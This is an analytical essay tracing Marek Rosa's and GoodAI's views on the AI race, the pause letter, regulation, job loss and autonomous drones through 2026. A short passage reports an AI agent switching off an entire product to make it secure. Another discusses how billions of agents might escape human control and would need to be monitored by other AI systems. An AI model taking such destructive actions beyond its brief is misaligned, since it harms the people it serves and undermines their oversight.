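At the Human-Level AI conference in Prague that August, the prizewinners joined a panel with guests from the United Nations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Afanasjeva told Velinger (2018, *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*) that, midway through the conference, more than 40% of respondents to the organisers' survey of attendees expected human-level AI within five to ten years.

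### Racing while warning about the race

GoodAI aimed to build general AI as fast as possible to help humanity. In the Tokyo report, Rosa and his coauthors listed nearly the same aim among the motives that can start a race, alongside economic dominance and lower costs, but did not say that it was their own. The AI Roadmap Institute also aimed both to reach general AI quickly and to avoid a race. On 10 May 2017 it gave a talk in Berlin called "How to get to general AI fast?", and 19 days later it held the Prague workshop on avoiding the race.

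Rosa told Red Herring that general AI will have the values of whoever creates it, so to keep it from "some villain", well-meaning developers should work on safety as well as algorithms, and not delay "without reason". He also warned against hasty deployment. His position is roughly that a good developer should research quickly but release slowly, and he still favored quick research in 2023, when he rejected a pause.

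Any developer can give this answer about itself. It would be reasonable if there were one group of good developers and everyone agreed on who belonged to it. By the logic of the model his colleagues cited, the answer also makes the race more dangerous, because a developer that sees a rival as a villain has high enmity towards it, and high enmity leads a team to give up safety for speed. The answer also leaves open what would count as a good reason to postpone.

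In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the assumption that a developer does better by racing, whatever its rivals do. They argue that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too, so it may not be in a developer's own interest.

Rosa's strongest point is that some developers will never cooperate. In 2017 he asked how anyone could guarantee a safe future with "unknown non-cooperators" about. The question was fair, given that a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 general AI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Of GoodAI's proposals, only the helpline might have reached those people. GoodAI's own speed probably made little difference, since it was never close to leading the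 race.

### Whether laboratories may agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He also warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argued that rivals break antitrust law if they agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, because customers get less for their money. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied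 that the companies didn't need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Gan found that a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule does, because its rivals slow only part of the way. If the plaintiffs win, companies will still be allowed to slow down alone, but the more effective collective restraint will be illegal unless the government imposes it.

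They also cite a July 2026 statement as an early sign of the alleged agreement. In it, senior employees of several laboratories described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a worldwide effort. This is close to what Stuttard and Slabukho had in mind with their guild, which suggests that a guild could face the same accusation.

The US government has so far preferred self-regulation. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and on 29 September six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed because each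 laboratory still gains as much from hurrying.

Petr Koubský, the Czech science editor, told Czech Radio's *Zpomalíme tempo vývoje AI modelů?* (2026) that the companies would not reach an agreement within America, let alone with China. He also suspected that stock market plans motivated Amodei's warning.

GoodAI's more modest proposals would probably survive the legal challenge, because a company can publish safety research or staff a helpline without agreeing with anyone about speed. A shared limit on speed is legally safer if a government sets it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with steps Anthropic would take voluntarily.

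## How did his view of danger, regulation and humanity's future change?

In 2016, Rosa wanted to address the dangers of AI by making it more like people. He told Radio Prague that an AI with a sense of the world similar to ours would be more likely to behave as we want, and that the skills it learned had to be safe for us. Shared understanding is not enough, however, since con artists also understand the world much as their victims do. Rosa also wanted people to use AI to augment their own intelligence, because they might otherwise be unable to answer some scientific questions.

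Rosa said more about rules in his August 2017 interview with Red Herring. He said AI should be a tool or an augmentation of natural intelligence and "should not become a separate species". He wanted companies and governments to put policy in place "before we reach a tipping point". He also disliked that some people presented only the hypothetical risks, and he saw no need to raise panic.

### The 2017 weapons letter

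Red Herring was asking him about an open letter to the governments that belong to a UN convention on weapons. The letter was about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, lists Rosa, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories in *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The signatories warned that such weapons would let armies fight on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can follow, and that terrorists and despots could use them too.

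GoodAI (2017) announced its signature under the headline "GoodAI supports ban on 'Killer Robots'". The press release, reprinted as the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), also described the letter as a call for a ban. GoodAI's announcement went further than the letter, which does not contain the word "ban". The signatories asked governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

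Rosa particularly feared cheap, intelligent drones. He told Red Herring that someone could produce them in millions, fit them with explosives and send them to find and destroy targets on their own. Part of this has happened. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the Ukrainian army now uses small groups of armed drones that decide among themselves which will attack first and when.

### Regulating after the harm

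By January 2023 Rosa had changed his mind about when to regulate, at least for ordinary products. *Forbes* asked him and other business people about the AI Act, then a draft EU law that sorts AI systems by risk, in an article translated as GoodAI's *What if Europe is too hard on AI?* (2023). Rosa said the healthiest solution would be to regulate after a problem has occurred. He expected people to object that this risks lives, and answered that "not innovating may cost us more lives". He also worried that start-ups would avoid any field where they could not tell whether they were breaking the rules.

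His answer has some force, because if regulators delay a good diagnostic tool, patients it would have saved die, and nobody can identify them. But waiting for a problem before regulating only works if the first problem is small enough to learn from. In 2017 Rosa had been talking about weapons and general AI, where the first problem might not be small. The change of subject therefore explains part of his change of view, but not all of it, because three months after giving this answer he took much the same position on the most powerful AI systems in the world.

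### What he told *Forbes* about the pause

In the April 2023 interview that GoodAI translated, *Forbes* asked Rosa about an open letter, which it wrongly described as a call by Musk and other technology leaders for OpenAI to halt AI development. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and specified that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". The institute's staff, not Musk, wrote it with advice from experts including Bengio. GoodAI was building game characters on existing GPT models at the time, and could have continued under the letter's terms.

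Rosa called demands to slow down "downright foolish", though he agreed that developers should be careful and that some regulation made sense. He said that a six-month delay would solve nothing, that ten years of "hysteria" had improved nothing, and that theoretical articles wouldn't help either. He thought developers had to build a system that works, which meant continuing to train while paying close attention to testing.

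The Future of Life Institute gave its best reply in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff accepted that the work would take longer than six months, but they wanted the pause so that competing companies could start agreeing on safety measures. They thought a public commitment by all the companies would relieve the pressure on each to keep going. They pointed to biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At a conference in 1975, the biologists agreed on rules that let the research go ahead safely.

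This reply addresses Rosa's own 2017 warning that competition might tempt well-meaning developers to release a system too early. The pause would also have allowed the testing he wanted, because developers could have kept testing GPT-4 and weaker models. His objection holds only for dangers that first appear in larger models, which nobody can test until someone trains them. That is a problem for any pause, and the institute proposed having the rules ready before training resumed.

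The companies never paused, so nobody found out who was right. Aguirre (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *The Pause Letter*, said they had, if anything, sped up. When the six months ran out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up or to guarantee that they behave ethically. This doesn't confirm Rosa's view that six months is too short, because the companies spent those months in the competition the pause was meant to prevent.

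Rosa and Bengio had both signed the weapons letter, but they responded differently to AI's unexpected acceleration. It made Rosa more eager to go on, while Bengio explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that it had led him to sign the pause letter, which he probably would not have done a year earlier.

Rosa also compared heavy regulation of AI to the rules for new medicines, which slow development, but he added that he wouldn't want to take an untested drug. That concession largely undermines his comparison, because people are willing to take new drugs because they are tested before release. Some people in the debate over pausing AI development wanted similar rules for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a proposal to ban the largest new models and perhaps put smaller ones under a regulator like the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines.

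Aguirre argued that regulation can help an industry grow. He credited the US aviation regulator with making flying safe and convenient. He blamed poor training and safety standards for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which in his view effectively closed down the American nuclear industry. Rosa could reply that the rules introduced after the accident did some of the damage to the industry. But a government that waits for a disaster is likely to write its rules in a panic, which is a problem for Rosa's preference for regulating afterwards.

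### The meteor and the billion agents

Speaking to *Forbes*, Rosa took the risk of job losses seriously and said they could have "brutal effects on society". He thought AI was as unlikely to kill everyone as a meteor was.

Rosa probably didn't mean the comparison as an exact estimate, but it implies a very low risk. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, which is a chance of about one in a million per century. Geologists can support that figure with a long record of impacts, but no such record exists for AI, and Rosa gave no argument for putting its risk that low.

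His next answer seems to conflict with that low estimate. He said GoodAI's own agent might inadvertently decide to do something dangerous, and that if there were billions of such agents "no one would have a chance to control them". He was reassured because his current agents could not learn from their mistakes and ran slowly enough for his staff to watch them in real time. He accepted that a faster agent could be more dangerous without controls. His low estimate therefore applied to the agents of 2023 and hardly at all to those he expected next.

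Both limits have weakened since then. Coding agents now fix their own failed work, and OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If one person could monitor ten agents at once, monitoring 10,000 would take a thousand people, and monitoring a billion would take a hundred million. Developers would have to leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems, and they would also have to establish that those systems were reliable.

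Single agents do not always do what people want either. Willison tells of GPT-6 Astra switching off a whole product to make it secure, a small example of the kind of accident Rosa had in mind.

Rosa's warning about billions of agents has held up much better than his comparison with a meteor. To put the risk at one in a million, he would need very strong evidence that people can keep control of far more capable agents, and Amodei's call for slower progress suggests that even Anthropic does not have it. Still, none of this shows that AI is likely to kill everyone. A product with its features switched off harms almost nobody, and an agent would have to get past many more obstacles to cause a catastrophe.

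### From better tools to no jobs

Rosa became steadily more pessimistic about AI's effect on work. In 2017 he told Red Herring that technology companies understood how automation would affect jobs and were motivated to deal with it. Days after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he told a Slovak newspaper, in an interview translated as GoodAI's *The Tipping Point* (2023), that people whose work AI took over would adapt by finding new jobs or using ChatGPT in their old ones. In the CzechCrunch interview that GoodAI translated, he said that refusing to use such tools would be like farming by hand when others have tractors.

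By December 2024 he no longer thought AI tools would save people's jobs. He told Kabát that AI would inevitably replace human workers, as trucks had replaced horses. He argued that people who work with AI stay employable only until they become the bottleneck, and then businesses have to choose machines to stay competitive. If an AI drafts a contract in a minute and a lawyer takes an hour to check it, they finish one contract an hour, while an AI that can be trusted without the lawyer finishes sixty.

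Rosa saw that this could also hurt the companies. If nobody earns a salary, nobody can buy what the machines make, and the traditional economy might collapse. He suggested that "AI states" might provide people with resources and ask for nothing in return, and mentioned universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He already had this worry in 2015, when he hoped that dividends from AI companies could support people, but he had since lost his confidence that people would find new work.

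In his May 2023 essay *Future Shock versus Effective Accelerationism*, Rosa set out a more radical idea for keeping up with AI (Rosa, 2023). He starts from the writer Alvin Toffler's idea of "future shock", the disorientation people feel when too much changes too quickly. He contrasts it with effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want to speed up technological progress, including AI, rather than restrain it. They see life as a physical process that keeps finding new ways to capture energy, and think people should adapt to change because they cannot escape it.

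Rosa was drawn to this view but had doubts about living in the world it describes. He wrote that few people would choose such a competitive society, and that he sometimes imagined longing for tranquillity himself. He suggested new human rights that would protect people from excessive change and guarantee them access to cognitive enhancements, such as devices connected to the brain. He thought people could guide superintelligent AI only by raising their own abilities to a similar level, and should work on that "rather than delaying AI development out of fear".

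The difficulty is timing, because brain implants are medical devices that developers have to test slowly on people, while AI developers can release new models every few months. Rosa knew how slow medical testing is, having complained about the pace of drug development. If people need enhancement before they can guide superintelligent AI, slowing AI down would give enhancement time to catch up. His later argument about jobs adds to the problem, because a company that drops slow human workers to stay competitive has the same reason to drop slow human supervisors.

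In an undated banner on his blog, Rosa calls himself a "Builder, accelerationist". The banner also lists Resilient Civilization, a project he announced in 2024, so it is probably from that year or later. The biography that accompanies his posts does not include the word "accelerationist".

### A resilient civilisation

Rosa launched that project on 22 May 2024 with a manifesto, *Society for Resilient Civilization* (Rosa, 2024). It proposed an open society of people and organisations who would work out how humanity can benefit from AI and still make its own decisions. Rosa wanted to stop "a few entities" from monopolising AI for selfish goals, and to have independent bodies check powerful AI projects, both public and private. When GoodAI ran its competition on the AI race, it was already worried about a "selected few" keeping the benefits.

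A month later, in *What Makes A Resilient Civilization?*, Rosa (2024) described how such a civilisation might work. He borrowed from the way programmers keep a stable version of their software and try out changes on a separate copy. One city could test a new tax, for example, and others could adopt it if it worked. He wanted a decentralised structure so that different groups could try different approaches. In the conversation with Kabát he extended this idea to government, saying that AI could take over some state functions under democratic control, with "no single point of failure". He also told Kabát that competent leaders did not have to be human. This was quite different from his 2017 description of AI as a tool, although he still spoke of keeping control over AI "as a tool".

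Decentralisation prevents one owner from controlling everything, but if a hundred cities run their services on the same model, a flaw in that model still affects all of them. Decentralisation also makes control harder in the way Rosa had described to *Forbes*, because more people run more powerful agents. He did not explain how to avoid both a monopoly and a billion uncontrolled agents.

In the June text he also rejected "banning, over-regulating, or limiting AI or any technology". He wanted people to build enough beneficial tools for society to withstand the harmful ones. Opposing limits on "any technology" is hard to reconcile with GoodAI's support for a ban on killer robots seven years earlier. It also seems inconsistent with the independent checks in his own manifesto, unless he meant that checks are acceptable as long as they don't slow anything down. That reading fits most of what he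 has said since 2023.

Rosa judged any policy by whether it makes civilisation more resilient and increases its future options, meaning the number of possibilities still open to humanity. This goal has stayed the same, and he had already listed it among the topics of his March 2017 conversation with Danaylov. He did not say how to count the options, and left that to the new society as one of its first tasks.

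The result of the test depends on the risk of extinction. Suppose that pressing ahead with AI gives humanity 10% more options if it goes well and none if everyone dies. With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, pressing ahead is clearly better. With a 5% chance it is still better on average, because 1.10 × 0.95 is about 1.05. With a 10% chance the result is 0.99, which is slightly worse than staying put. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how Rosa's case for speed depends on the low risk he assumed in his meteor comparison. Delay also keeps the choice open because, unlike extinction, it can be reversed.

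### Drones for rescue and defence

GoodAI's drone project began with civilian uses. *Embodied collectives* lists crime prevention, search and rescue, and wildlife protection as the company's main interests, under the heading "Safety as a Human Right". In August 2023, GoodAI showed a language-model agent learning to control a drone. In December 2024, it announced that South Africa's aviation authority had approved its Groundstation software for remote drone operations. A working prototype of a dock followed in June 2025.

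Rosa added defence to his pitch when GoodAI presented its autonomous drones, Prometheus, that November. He listed "defense and logistics in contested or jammed environments" among the possible uses, along with rescue work and industrial inspection. He also announced that a new company, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, would turn the prototypes into a product. In April 2026 a drone from Rosa's team, operating without GPS or a pilot, entered a building through a window, flew through smoke and narrow corridors, and came out again. Staff gave it only high-level directions with a few mouse clicks.

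On its sales page, GoodAI presents Rosa's drones as a European capability for search and rescue, "defense logistics" and critical infrastructure. It calls the technology "dual-use by design", meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and says it is open to defence work that fits European security and democratic values. It is also looking for investors that specialise in defence. Its slogan is that the drones "stop being tools and start being teammates". They fly themselves, while a person stays in command and sets the goals.

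Neither Rosa nor GoodAI describes any work on weapons, and using drones to deliver supplies or search a burning building does not conflict with the 2017 letter. But its signatories said they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into autonomous weapons. Drones that can find people inside a building without a pilot or a radio link could be turned into such weapons. GoodAI also plans to license the software to other drone manufacturers, and would then have to rely on contracts to control what those drones carry.

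When GoodAI presented the second prototype in June 2026, it argued that "this technology will exist" and that what matters is who builds it and where. Rosa had made a similar argument about general AI in 2017, when he said that good developers should not delay without reason because a villain might succeed first. He now gave Europe the role of the good developers. In the weapons letter, though, he and the other signatories had assumed that governments could still prevent an arms race and had asked them to try, which would make little sense if dangerous technology will exist whatever anyone does.

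The argument is reasonable for rescue drones, which save lives no matter who builds them, but weaker for military technology, because each company that acts on it gives its rivals another reason to do the same. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.
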